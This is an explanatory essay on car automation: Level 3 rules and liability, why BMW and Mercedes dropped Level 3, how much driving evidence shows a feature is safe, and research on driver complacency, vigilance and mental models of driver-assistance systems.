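Stability control seems to have fared better than anti-lock brakes. Vaa (2013) notes that it appears to reduce every type of accident except those with pedestrians, cyclists and animals, and calls the contrast something of a paradox. Drivers in Vadeby's survey reported about the same extra willingness to take risks in both situations, so it is not obvious that stability control did better because drivers didn't compensate for it. In *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control*, af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2024) argue that earlier studies may have overstated the benefits by overlooking differences between people who bought the system and those who didn't, and by neglecting how drivers adapt over long periods.

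### Level 3 and the promise of a warning

The manufacturer of a Level 3 car promises only that the system will detect when the driver needs to take over and give the driver time to respond.

UN Regulation 157 sets rules for cars that drive themselves within a highway lane. It allowed speeds up to 60 km/h (37 mph) when it came into force in 2021, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h (81 mph) from 2023. When the system reaches its operating limits or detects a fault, it has to signal the driver to take over, strengthen the signal if she doesn't respond, and keep driving in the meantime. It also has to check that she is in her seat, belted and awake.

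The car waits at least ten seconds for the driver to take over. If she doesn't, it begins a "minimum risk maneuver", switching on its hazard lights and slowing to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 meters per second squared. After a severe failure, it may start this maneuver immediately. Stopping in a highway lane is risky, but usually less so than continuing with nobody in control.

At 37 mph, a car travels about 550 feet in the ten seconds and needs another 110 feet to stop at the maximum permitted braking rate. At 81 mph, the two distances are about 1,180 and 530 feet, or a third of a mile in all. The system has to keep the car safe over that whole distance after detecting that the driver needs to take over, which is far easier in a traffic jam. Measured takeover times vary widely, so ten seconds may or may not be enough for the driver.

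A warning covers only the failures that the system detects. If the system misses a tire in the road, it gives no warning, and a driver who is reading her email will not step in. A Level 3 system therefore has to meet two of the conditions at once. It must warn the driver early enough of the failures it can detect, and the failures it misses must be rare enough given the harm they do.

Tesla does not promise that Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, will warn drivers in time to take over, as a Level 3 system should. A driver who relied on its visibility alerts could be warned too late. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports NHTSA's finding that the failures occurred both before and after software updates.

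Regulation 157 governs the approval of cars and leaves liability to national law. In Germany, a driver may turn her attention away from traffic while a Level 3 system is driving, but she must take over without delay when the system prompts her to, or when it obviously can no longer handle the driving. The vehicle's registered keeper is liable to victims whether or not anyone was at fault. An insurer usually pays, and may then claim against the manufacturer if the car was defective. The driver can avoid liability by showing that she did what the law required.

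Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further in protecting the person behind the wheel. Once its rules apply, she will generally be immune from prosecution for how an authorized car drives itself, and the company that obtained the authorization will be responsible instead. She will become responsible again if the car asks her to take over and the time allowed runs out.

### Who still sells Level 3 cars?

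By late 2026, the two manufacturers that had led the market, BMW and Mercedes-Benz, had withdrawn their Level 3 systems. heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reported in February that only these two were offering Level 3, and that BMW was about to drop it from the 7 Series. Mercedes had already temporarily scrapped Drive Pilot, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. Carscoops reports that Stellantis has also retreated from Level 3. Private buyers in Europe and the United States now appear to have no new Level 3 car to choose.

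Price and narrow operating limits seem to have mattered more than safety. According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), BMW charged €6,000 for a system that worked only on highways at up to 60 km/h. BMWBLOG adds that it did not work in construction zones, at toll plazas, in rain or in wintry conditions below 3°C (37°F). S&P Global (2026) reports that these systems regularly deactivated and did not meet customers' expectations. BMW's head of research and development said in March that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable.

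The Level 2 system that BMW offers instead lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, but they have to watch the road throughout. It costs €1,450 in the iX3, and electrive expects a similar price in the 7 Series. It doesn't need lidar, an expensive sensor that measures distance with laser light. BMW found this cheaper feature, which works in a wide range of conditions, easier to sell than an expensive one that needs no supervision but works only in traffic jams on mild, dry days.

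DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* describes a new highway system that can change lanes and take exits at up to 85 mph, and compares it to General Motors' hands-free Super Cruise. Mercedes is also introducing a city-street system, which it classifies as Level 2.

Other companies still plan to offer Level 3 or something like it. GM plans to introduce its "eyes-off" system in the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ before extending it to other models (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Volkswagen has a permit to test Level 3 cars in Hefei, China, and is aiming for deliveries in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*).

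### What 999 good stops can prove

A driver's own experience may not be enough to show that a feature is safe to ignore. Even if her car has stopped at 999 stop signs in a row, its true failure rate could still be much too high.

Statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate how high. Let *p* be the chance of a failure at each sign and *n* the number of signs passed without one. The probability of such a run is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that remains reasonably compatible with the record:

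(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 999 flawless stops, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/999, or one in 333. If the failure rate were higher than that, a car would have less than a 5 percent chance of making 999 stops without a failure. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

In the earlier stop-sign example, watching was no longer worthwhile once the feature failed at fewer than one in 32,000 signs. To establish a rate that low, the driver would need to see it work at about 96,000 signs in a row, which would take 32 years for the commuter who passes 3,000 signs a year. Even then, his evidence would apply only to the same feature on similar roads, and a software update could make much of it obsolete.

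A manufacturer can collect evidence much faster than a single driver can. A million cars that each pass 20 stop signs a day would make 96,000 stops in about seven minutes. But the manufacturer has to find out about every miss, including those where the driver braked and never reported it. It also needs a representative sample, because seven minutes of driving in clear weather would reveal little about how the feature performs in fog.

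Even a fleet would need years to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show this. Americans were then dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

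That is the easy case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock estimated that the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to show that its fatality rate was 20 percent lower than that of human drivers. Distinguishing two low rates requires data on many deaths, and deaths are infrequent. The commuter, at 6,000 miles a year, would need about 46,000 years to cover even the distance required in the case with no deaths.

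### Robotaxis

At Level 4, passengers never have to take over the driving. Ewing (2026), in *Tesla begins offering rides in a car without a steering wheel*, reports that Waymo had 4,000 driverless vehicles offering paid rides in 14 American cities. Tesla had authorization for 314 in Texas, including 45 Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel. When something goes wrong, the vehicle or a remote worker must handle it, and Ewing notes that Waymo, Tesla and other operators all depend on human assistance.

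The passenger can ignore the driving because she has no way to improve it, so her freedom to ignore it is not evidence that the ride is safe. The company needs a safety record to show that. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse, 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

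These differences are large and come from real passenger service as well as testing. But Waymo's own researchers did the study, and matching human crash data to the same streets and conditions involves judgment. The results also don't apply to Tesla or any other operator, whose vehicles use different sensors and software.

The study covered too few miles to show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the average American rate, human drivers would have had about 0.6 deaths over the same 56.7 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would prove little. A fleet of 4,000 cars can reach the 275 million miles needed much sooner than RAND's hundred cars, because each would have to drive only about 69,000 miles.

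### What "every time" means

Nothing in a car works every time. In 2014, General Motors recalled more than a million cars because their electric power steering could suddenly cut out. When drivers say that a feature works every time, they can reasonably mean that its failures are so rare, so mild or so well covered by something else that watching it isn't worth the effort.

Drivers can't learn from their own driving that a feature is reliable enough to forget, even when the feature is power steering. Someone who drives 300 hours a year for 40 years without a power steering failure has driven 12,000 hours. By the rule of three, her steering could still fail as often as once every 4,000 hours. In a million cars driven as much as hers, that would be 75,000 failures a year. She can forget about her steering because engineers have tested it, millions of other people have used it, and a manufacturer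 that discovers a dangerous defect has to recall the cars.

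## Can people keep watching a system that almost never fails?

Chemical plant engineers met this problem decades before carmakers did. By the early 1980s, computers could run a plant under normal conditions while an operator sat in the control room in case something went wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this left the operator with an impossible job. Designers automated the plant because they thought people were unreliable, then asked a person to check that the automation was working.

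"Vigilance" experiments test how well people watch for rare signals. Drawing on them, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect the rare problems. But someone must then notice if the alarm itself breaks, and she expected operators to monitor equipment badly once it had worked acceptably for a long time.

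She doubted that the obvious remedies would work. Plants could make operators keep a log of the readings, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert would destroy their trust in it. She cited an experiment in which people did worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. A driver whose car misses half of all stop signs similarly has to watch for every sign and check what the car is doing.

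Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people supervise machines, describes an "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). As designers add automation and make it more reliable, the people overseeing it know less about what is going on and become less likely to take over when needed. In *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (2018), she notes that people can lose track intentionally or unintentionally. A driver may decide to read a message, or may look at the road but take little of it in.

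In Endsley's conundrum, the system does more of the work and also fails less often. Most experimenters have varied only one change at a time, and evidence about one may not apply to the other.

### How attention slips

The vigilance experiments that Bainbridge relied on go back to the psychologist Norman Mackworth. In the 1940s, he had volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and report when it occasionally made a double jump. The share of jumps they caught fell by roughly 10 to 15 percent in the first half hour and more slowly after that. They still caught most of the jumps after two hours, so it is too strong to call sustained watching "impossible".

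Rarity itself also makes people miss things, even when they have only just started looking. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to give up each search sooner.

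The stop-sign feature in the earlier examples also fails one time in a hundred, but its driver wouldn't necessarily miss 30 percent of the failures, because a stop sign is much easier to see than a tool in a cluttered image. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) also found that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, an option a driver doesn't have once she has passed the sign. The finding suggests that many of those misses came from pressing the button too quickly.

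A higher miss rate need not mean more misses. By the same figures, people missed about 35 tools in a thousand images when tools were common and only three when they were rare. They were four times as likely to miss each rare tool, but there were only one-fiftieth as many to find.

The driver may also be wide awake and able to spot a failure, but paying attention to her phone or a conversation instead.

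These causes call for different remedies. A rest should help a driver whose vigilance has declined over a long drive, but she may still overlook a kind of failure she hasn't seen for a month. Taking away her phone removes one distraction but makes her task duller.

### Steady automation and missed failures

The experiment that made automation complacency measurable was *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993).

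Volunteers without pilot training steered a simple flight simulation with a joystick and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. When the routine missed a malfunction, the volunteers had to catch it. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. For some volunteers, the routine always handled 14 of them (87.5 percent). For others, it always handled nine (56 percent), and for others still, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

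Volunteers with the variable routine caught about 82 percent of the malfunctions it missed, while those with a constant routine caught about 33 percent. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. Average reliability was about 72 percent in both arrangements, so the volunteers with a constant routine seem to have relaxed because it was steady.

In a second experiment, the volunteers only had to watch the gauges, with no steering or fuel to manage. They caught nearly all the malfunctions that the routine missed, whether its reliability was constant or variable. A simple loss of vigilance is therefore unlikely to explain the first result. The volunteers could watch the gauges well enough, but they put their attention elsewhere when they had other work to do.

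Bailey and Scerbo (2007) also used a flight simulation, but with reliability in the high 90-percent range. As the system became more reliable, people trusted it more and became worse at noticing its failures. This finding is closer to Endsley's conundrum than that of the 1993 experiment, because reliability itself made the difference.

Even so, failures in such experiments are far more common than in a good car. The better routine in the 1993 experiment missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, or 12 an hour. That was not far above the rate for the Level 2 cars that AAA tested in about 2020, which had a problem every eight miles. At 60 mph, that would be seven or eight an hour. But a feature that works in 99 percent of hours fails once in a hundred hours, or 1,200 times less often than the routine.

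### Misses keep people watching

Two equally reliable systems can demand different amounts of attention. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) describes an experiment in which student pilots did a tracking task, similar to keeping an aircraft steady, while a second display showed nearby traffic. An alarm warned of possible collisions, but it was correct for only 75 percent of the aircraft.

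In the first experiment, the simple on-off alarm missed ten real conflicts and gave ten false alarms for every 80 aircraft. In the second, it missed four and gave 16 false alarms, for the same total number of errors. With more false alarms, pilots responded less readily when the alarm sounded, but they did better at the tracking task.

An alarm that misses some traffic conflicts gives pilots a reason to keep checking for other aircraft themselves, because there may be a conflict even when the alarm is silent. If the alarm rarely misses anything, they can concentrate on flying until it sounds, although they may learn to ignore some of its warnings if some are false. A stop-sign feature that occasionally runs a sign should therefore keep a driver more watchful than one that occasionally stops for nothing.

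*Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) reported this pattern in a driving-simulator experiment. Forty-eight people drove through a simulated suburb in a car with automatic emergency braking. The system missed hazards for some drivers, worked perfectly for others, and gave false alarms for a third group. The researchers called the car Level 3, but drivers had to monitor it, which is a Level 2 task under J3016.

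Drivers were more vigilant when the braking system was less sensitive, meaning that it missed more hazards but gave fewer false alarms. They also did better when the system failed in a way that could have been fatal.

Better performance in one staged failure does not justify selling a car that misses more hazards. A driver whose brakes regularly miss hazards faces many more failures, so a manufacturer has to consider both how well drivers handle an emergency and how many emergencies its design creates.

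### Is 70 percent reliable enough?

One figure from this research, the minimum reliability at which an aid is useful, is easy to misapply to cars. Wickens and Dixon (2007) reviewed 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids, which tell a person whether something is wrong, as a collision warning does. They found that an aid helped people's performance if it was at least about 70 percent reliable and made it worse if it was less reliable than that. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at about 75 percent.

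An aid that is wrong 35 percent of the time can do harm because, according to Wickens and Colcombe, people may keep depending on it even when they would do better without it. Wickens and Dixon found that reliability mattered more when people were busy, presumably because they had less time to check the aid's advice.

The 70 percent figure concerns whether an aid is useful, not when it is safe to look away. A 75 percent reliable alarm helps a pilot because she combines it with what she sees on the traffic display. If she stopped looking at the display, she would miss every conflict that the alarm missed, which in the first cockpit experiment would have been ten out of 46.

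A warning system that detects 75 percent of stop signs could be useful to a driver who does her own braking, but a car that did the braking itself and ran one stop sign in four would be dangerous.

The reliability figure for a warning includes both misses and false alarms, while the earlier stop-sign percentages cover only misses, so 75 percent means something different in each case.

### The taller the tree, the harder it falls

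Researchers have also tested the other half of Endsley's conundrum by changing how much of the job a system does. In a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch and colleagues (2014) found that as automation did more of the job, people performed better while it worked and worse when it failed. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) compares this to how taller trees fall harder.

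The experiments behind the lumberjack comparison compared different degrees of automation, so they aren't evidence that people cope worse with more reliable systems. A low degree might mean showing a pilot where nearby aircraft are, while a high degree might mean telling her to climb, or climbing for her. Either kind of system could be 80 or 99.9 percent reliable.

Wickens describes an experiment with a simulated robot arm like those astronauts use. Some people steered the arm themselves, some followed a guide line on the screen, and some supervised an autopilot that followed the line. After hours of practice, they did six trials in which everything worked. In the seventh, wrong coordinates made the line lead into a table. People with the autopilot had performed best in the normal trials but coped worst with the failure. The guide line alone gave people much of the benefit in normal trials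 and did little harm when it was wrong.

In cars, the equivalent comparison is between a lane-departure warning and a lane-centering system that steers. In a similar comparison in the 2020 simulator experiment, greater automation made drivers perform significantly worse, whichever kind of error the braking system tended to make. A driver may therefore be less ready to take over from a more automated car, even if it fails just as often as a less automated one.

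Endsley attributes the loss of readiness to reduced situation awareness, meaning that people know less about what is happening and what will happen next. Wickens is more cautious about this explanation. The meta-analysis found a weak but statistically significant decline in awareness as automation increased, and he points out that the correlation doesn't prove causation.

There is better evidence that people can recover some of what they lose. In a second experiment that Wickens describes, 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. The aid worked perfectly for several sessions, then directed an aircraft toward another one. Even an alert controller needs a way to see that a recommendation is wrong. Half the controllers had an extra display showing the aircraft's altitudes, and they coped much better with this first failure. The display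 also slightly improved their normal performance.

### Forty minutes behind the wheel

Like Mackworth's volunteers, drivers in an automated car watch for long periods and rarely have to act. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch for hazards. The share of hazards they detected fell steeply as the drive went on, and their reactions slowed.

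The drivers rated the job of watching as demanding and stressful, and they had trouble staying engaged. Someone can therefore work hard at watching and still get worse at it, which makes reports of high mental effort under automation difficult to interpret.

Greenlee and colleagues compared earlier and later parts of an automated drive, so their result does not show how much attention the same people would have lost if they had steered for 40 minutes themselves. A simulator also removes the danger that might keep a driver alert on a real highway.

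Drivers can begin to trust a car even faster than that. In a Japanese simulator experiment, 55 people who had never used Level 2 automation rated their trust in the car from 0 to 100. The average rose from about 54 at the start to 58 after a five-minute briefing, then to 69 after a short practice drive in which nothing went wrong. It was still 68 after a 15-minute drive that ended with the car ahead braking too hard for the automation to handle, so that the driver had to take over.

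One briefing described little more than the driver's duty to monitor the road, another explained how the system sensed its surroundings, and a third focused on the system's limits. Which briefing drivers received made no significant difference to how their trust developed. A few minutes of uneventful driving raised trust more than any of the briefings did, even though such a short drive provides almost no evidence about rare failures.

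Drivers whose trust grew more tended to report more mind-wandering during the automated drive. This correlation doesn't show that trust caused the mind-wandering, and drivers may not have remembered accurately how much their minds wandered. The briefings did affect drivers' behavior. Drivers who had learned how the system worked looked at its display more and took over faster than those who had learned about its limits, but they were no faster than drivers who had received the minimal briefing.

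### Four weeks in a Volvo

In road studies, researchers can follow drivers long enough to see them get used to a real car. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) reports an IIHS trial in which volunteers spent four weeks driving a Volvo S90 with adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that adds lane centering. The researchers recorded how often drivers took both hands off the wheel or did something distracting that occupied their eyes and hands.

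The drivers were split into three groups of ten, ten and nine. In the last two weeks, drivers were more likely to be distracted or hands-free when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually. In the first two groups, drivers using Pilot Assist were also more likely to be distracted or hands-free in the last two weeks than in the first two weeks, as one would expect if they relaxed with experience.

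The third group did not follow that pattern, as its nine drivers were often distracted or hands-free with Pilot Assist from the start. Reagan and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that the group may have driven a lot in conditions where the system worked well. If so, how much a driver has seen the system work well may matter more than how many weeks she has had the car.

The trial has three weaknesses as evidence of automation complacency. A driver with both hands off the wheel can still watch the road closely. Drivers also chose when to switch on Pilot Assist, and they may have used it mostly on easy stretches of road, where they would have been more tempted to pick up a phone with or without the system. Finally, the researchers did not vary the system's reliability, so the trial can't show how its failure rate affected drivers' behavior.

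### Drivers who seemed to pay more attention

In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, a study for the AAA Foundation, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) at the University of Utah found signs of the opposite, at least at first. They studied 30 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system. Each drove one of five car models on two highways near Salt Lake City, the straight, busy I-15 and the winding, mountainous I-80. The drivers then drove the car to work for six to eight weeks and came back to repeat the test.

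During the test, a device on the driver's arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver pressed a button as soon as she felt it. The harder she has to concentrate on driving, the longer this usually takes. Parked drivers took an average of 354 milliseconds. On the road, they took longer, and longer still with Level 2 on:

| Highway | Practice with the car | Manual driving | Level 2 driving | Difference |
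|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-15 (straight) | Before | 431 ms | 476 ms | 45 ms |
| I-15 (straight) | After 6–8 weeks | 419 ms | 439 ms | 20 ms |
| I-80 (winding) | Before | 435 ms | 483 ms | 48 ms |
| I-80 (winding) | After 6–8 weeks | 434 ms | 479 ms | 45 ms |

Strayer and colleagues conclude that Level 2 did not reduce the drivers' workload as intended, and that the drivers may have paid more attention to the road when using it. More than half of the difference disappeared with practice on the straight highway, but it hardly changed on the winding one.

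The differences are small compared with the variation between individual responses, and a driver who responded slowly to a vibration could have been watching the road carefully or wondering what a symbol on the dashboard meant. Two measures of brain activity, one of mental effort and one of visual engagement, did not differ significantly between manual and Level 2 driving. A researcher sat in the car throughout the test, which may have discouraged drivers from relaxing.

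Cameras recorded the drivers during their weeks of commuting. The drivers used Level 2 more than 70 percent of the time, though less when driving was demanding. As they gained experience, they received more warnings from the system and did more things unrelated to driving. The increase in unrelated activities did not depend on whether Level 2 was on, so the drivers may have become more comfortable in the car. The Volvo drivers, by contrast, were more distracted with the system on than off.

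In surveys, the Utah drivers said they did more things unrelated to driving when using Level 2 and grew more comfortable letting their minds wander. They also said they kept monitoring the system in case they had to take over. People can believe both, but their survey answers can't establish whether they would have noticed a failure in time.

Earlier road studies also had mixed results. Strayer and colleagues cite some in which drivers kept monitoring the road safely under Level 2, and others that found no change in heart rate or mind-wandering. They also cite one in which drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time, and another in which drivers were up to 50 percent more likely to do something unrelated to driving.

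Experiments with pilots in the 1970s produced similarly conflicting results. According to MITRE, an American research organization, work by Ephrath and Curry seemed to favor automatic control for detecting failures, while Kessel and Wickens repeatedly got less favorable results. Automation gives a pilot more time to look at the instruments, but only a pilot who is steering can feel through the controls that the aircraft is responding strangely. A driver resting her hands on the wheel of a lane-centering car is somewhere between steering and watching.

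### Is looking away always a mistake?

Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued in *Attention and complacency* that many researchers had called people complacent without showing that they were doing anything wrong. Someone with several things to watch *should* look less often at the one that seldom fails. Even if she divides her attention perfectly, she will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it does fail. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, researchers have to work out how often she should look and show that she looked less often.

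A simple calculation illustrates the point. Suppose failures occur at random at a rate of λ per second, and each one does *h* dollars of harm per second until someone notices it. A glance costs *c* dollars of attention. If a person glances every *T* seconds, she notices a failure after *T*/2 seconds on average, so her total cost per second is

*c* / *T* + λ*hT* / 2

The first part falls as she waits longer between glances, and the second part rises. The total is lowest when

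*T* = √(2*c* / λ*h*)

If the failure rate λ falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, the person watching should glance a tenth as often. She will then take ten times as long to notice each failure, and someone who tested her on a single failure would find her much worse at her job. Yet she is following the best policy, and delays do a tenth as much harm as before.

This calculation suits a slowly overheating tank better than a car. If a car drifts out of its lane at 70 mph, the driver has to correct it almost immediately, and taking ten times as long to notice may be no better than not noticing at all.

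Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) met Moray and Inagaki's demand for a standard to judge checking against. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system using a computer aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis, so they could count how many each student skipped. The students tended to check less than necessary, although those who had seen the aid make mistakes in training checked more. Moray and Inagaki could still reply that skipping some checks may be sensible if checking takes time and the aid is usually right.

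To test whether people miss failures just because they are looking elsewhere, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) repeated the flight simulation with the automated gauges moved to the center of the screen. Volunteers with steady automation still did poorly at catching its failures, while those with variable automation did well. This suggests that where people look is only part of the reason they miss failures, and that they also take in less of what they see when the automation is steady.

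Moray and Inagaki's objection is strongest against laboratory studies in which volunteers face no consequences for missing a gauge. It is much weaker on the road, where a failure can do so much harm that even a very reliable feature is worth watching, as in the earlier stop-sign example. A driver who stops watching such a feature is making an understandable mistake, but still a mistake.

### Why the findings differ

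Much of the disagreement comes from studying drivers at different stages of experience. The Utah drivers seemed most attentive when Level 2 was new to them, a researcher sat beside them and the road was demanding. After weeks of practice, the difference shrank on the easy road. Two of the three Volvo groups also changed with experience. Drivers probably watch an unfamiliar system carefully and relax as they see it work, but the third Volvo group suggests that some may relax almost immediately.

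The studies also measured different things. Slower responses to a vibration suggest a higher mental workload and holding a phone suggests distraction, but neither shows whether the driver would catch a failure. Drivers in Greenlee and colleagues' simulator experiment found watching hard work and still got worse at it, so the extra workload in Utah need not contradict that decline.

In the flight experiments, people caught nearly all the failures when they had nothing else to do, but missed most of them when they also had to steer and manage fuel. A driver using a Level 2 system has less driving to do, but her phone may distract her.

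A large enough drop in a car's failure rate can outweigh the driver's loss of attention, so greater reliability doesn't necessarily create the danger that Koopman fears at stop signs. In the 1993 experiment, steady automation raised the share of failures that people missed from 18 to 67 percent, or by a factor of 3.7. If a more reliable car caused the same increase in missed failures, the driver would be worse off only if the car's failure rate had fallen by a factor of less than 3.7.

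A driver can also lose only so much attention. Suppose she catches 95 percent of failures at first and misses 5 percent. If she stops watching completely, she misses all of them, which is 20 times the original share. So if the feature becomes more than 20 times as reliable, fewer failures will go uncorrected than when she was watching carefully. The danger Koopman describes arises when the improvement is smaller than that.

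No experiment has measured how much attention drivers lose at the failure rates of a very good car. Researchers make failures frequent in the laboratory so they can observe them, and in the road studies they measured how drivers behaved but staged no failures. If a car missed one stop sign in 3,000, the commuter in the earlier examples would see about one miss a year. To record a hundred misses, researchers would have to follow a hundred such commuters for a year and notice every miss.

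## How do drivers learn where a system fails, and how do they compensate?

A driver who knows where a feature fails can save her attention for those places, like the driver in the earlier example whose lane centering fails only in tunnels. Her *mental model* is her working idea of what the system does, where it fails and how it behaves when it fails. It can be useful without being technically correct. If she thinks heavy rain interferes with her car's radar when it actually interferes with the camera, she will still take the wheel at the right time.

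*Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) found that users' mental model of the system influenced how they reacted when it failed, but their level of trust in it had no effect.

### Before the first drive

Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) write in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* that the owner's manual should be a driver's main source of information about a feature's limits, but that nobody knows how often drivers read it. A manual can also omit important limits. Ford's did not mention that above 65 mph the cruise control does not respond to stationary cars. Some buyers get an introduction from the dealer, and others watch online videos, one of which shows a driver playing cards while the car steers.

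Buyers could also easily confuse features with similar names. Russell and colleagues counted 39 models with "lane centering", which steers continuously, and 147 with "lane keeping", which only nudges the car back when it is about to leave the lane.

The IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five Level 2 systems without saying who made them. According to Ratchet+Wrench's *IIHS report Tesla drivers confused on Autopilot* (2019), 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33 percent or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought they could nap while using it. Many respondents probably knew that Autopilot was Tesla's system, so the survey can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the company's reputation.

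Once a driver starts using the feature, her own experience takes over. Koopman expects it to outweigh even a bold-type warning in the manual.

He also expects drivers to learn about each of the car's abilities separately, but what they learn about one can affect what they expect of another. Russell and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Itoh (2012) in which some drivers expected adaptive cruise control to brake for a car that was already stationary. These drivers had repeatedly watched the system slow down behind cars that were coming to a stop, and Itoh suggests that this led to their expectation. The two situations look almost alike to a driver, but a system like Ford's treats them differently.

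### One cruise control, three descriptions

Matthias Beggiato, a psychologist at Chemnitz University of Technology, tested how much the first description of a system matters in his doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*. He and Josef Krems published this part in 2013.

Fifty-one people drove the same 35 miles of simulated highway three times within six weeks, with identical adaptive cruise control. Beforehand, a third read a correct description of the system, a third read one that left out the system's problems, and the rest read one that added problems that never occurred.

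All the drivers worked on a visual search task on a screen while driving. Beggiato counted how often they completed it, reasoning that drivers who expect trouble will pause the task. Drivers with the correct description paused it when a situation arose that the cruise control might not handle. Those with the idealized description did so only after the system had failed once in such a situation.

The drivers who had read about imaginary problems soon forgot them, and by the second drive they had become less cautious in the places where those problems were supposed to happen. After using the system, all three groups' mental models had moved toward that of the correctly informed drivers.

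The drivers given the idealized description seem to have learned from experience, but they had to meet each problem unprepared first, which was harmless in a simulator. They also drove the same stretch of road each time, so some may have remembered where the system failed without understanding why, which would not help them much on another highway.

### Three and a half hours

Drivers seem to learn the basics quickly. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015), 15 people new to adaptive cruise control read the manual and then drove a real car over the same route ten times in two months. Their learning, trust and acceptance leveled off after the fifth drive, when they had driven 115 miles in about three and a half hours.

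The improvement followed a "power law", in which each doubling of practice brings the same proportional gain. If *T₁* is the number of mistakes on the first drive, the number on drive *n* is

*Tₙ* = *T₁* × *n*⁻ᵇ

where *b* describes how fast the person learns. With an invented value of 0.3 for *b*, mistakes fall to 81 percent of their original level on the second drive, 62 percent on the fifth and 50 percent on the tenth. About three-quarters of the improvement over ten drives has come by the fifth.

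Three and a half hours is enough to learn the controls and see how the car behaves in ordinary traffic. But a failure that happens on average once in 100 hours has only about a 3 percent chance of occurring in that time. A driver can therefore become sure of how the system behaves long before she has seen its rarer faults.

Reading about those faults beforehand helps only for a while. All 15 drivers had read the manual, but they tended to forget the limitations they didn't experience. Beggiato and colleagues recommend that cars periodically remind drivers of these limitations. Reminders would be most useful for rare and dangerous faults, because drivers have few chances to experience them safely.

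Endsley, who described the automation conundrum, kept a diary of her first six months with a Tesla Model S and published it as *Autonomous driving systems*. She reported problems with training, distraction and developing a mental model of the system. She also described unexpected interactions between modes and "mode confusion", which means losing track of which functions are on. A driver with mode confusion may know what lane centering can do and still be wrong about whether it is steering.

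Endsley's awareness of her surroundings became more variable with the automation, rather than simply worse. Her diary covers one driver, who had studied automation for decades and was looking for problems, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary owners have them. But if an expert had trouble forming a mental model of the car, other people probably do too.

### Failures that drivers can learn

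Koopman's distinction between limitations and misbehaviors is largely about what a driver can learn. A driver can understand on the first day that a feature doesn't try to detect traffic lights, which is a limitation, and handle every light herself. But if the feature misbehaves by swerving suddenly for no apparent reason, she learns only that it might do so again.

Many limits are a matter of degree, such as how much haze counts as fog. Koopman wants the car to enforce these limits itself by detecting the fog, alerting the driver and handing over control in an orderly way. Otherwise, the driver can only learn where a limit is by exceeding it.

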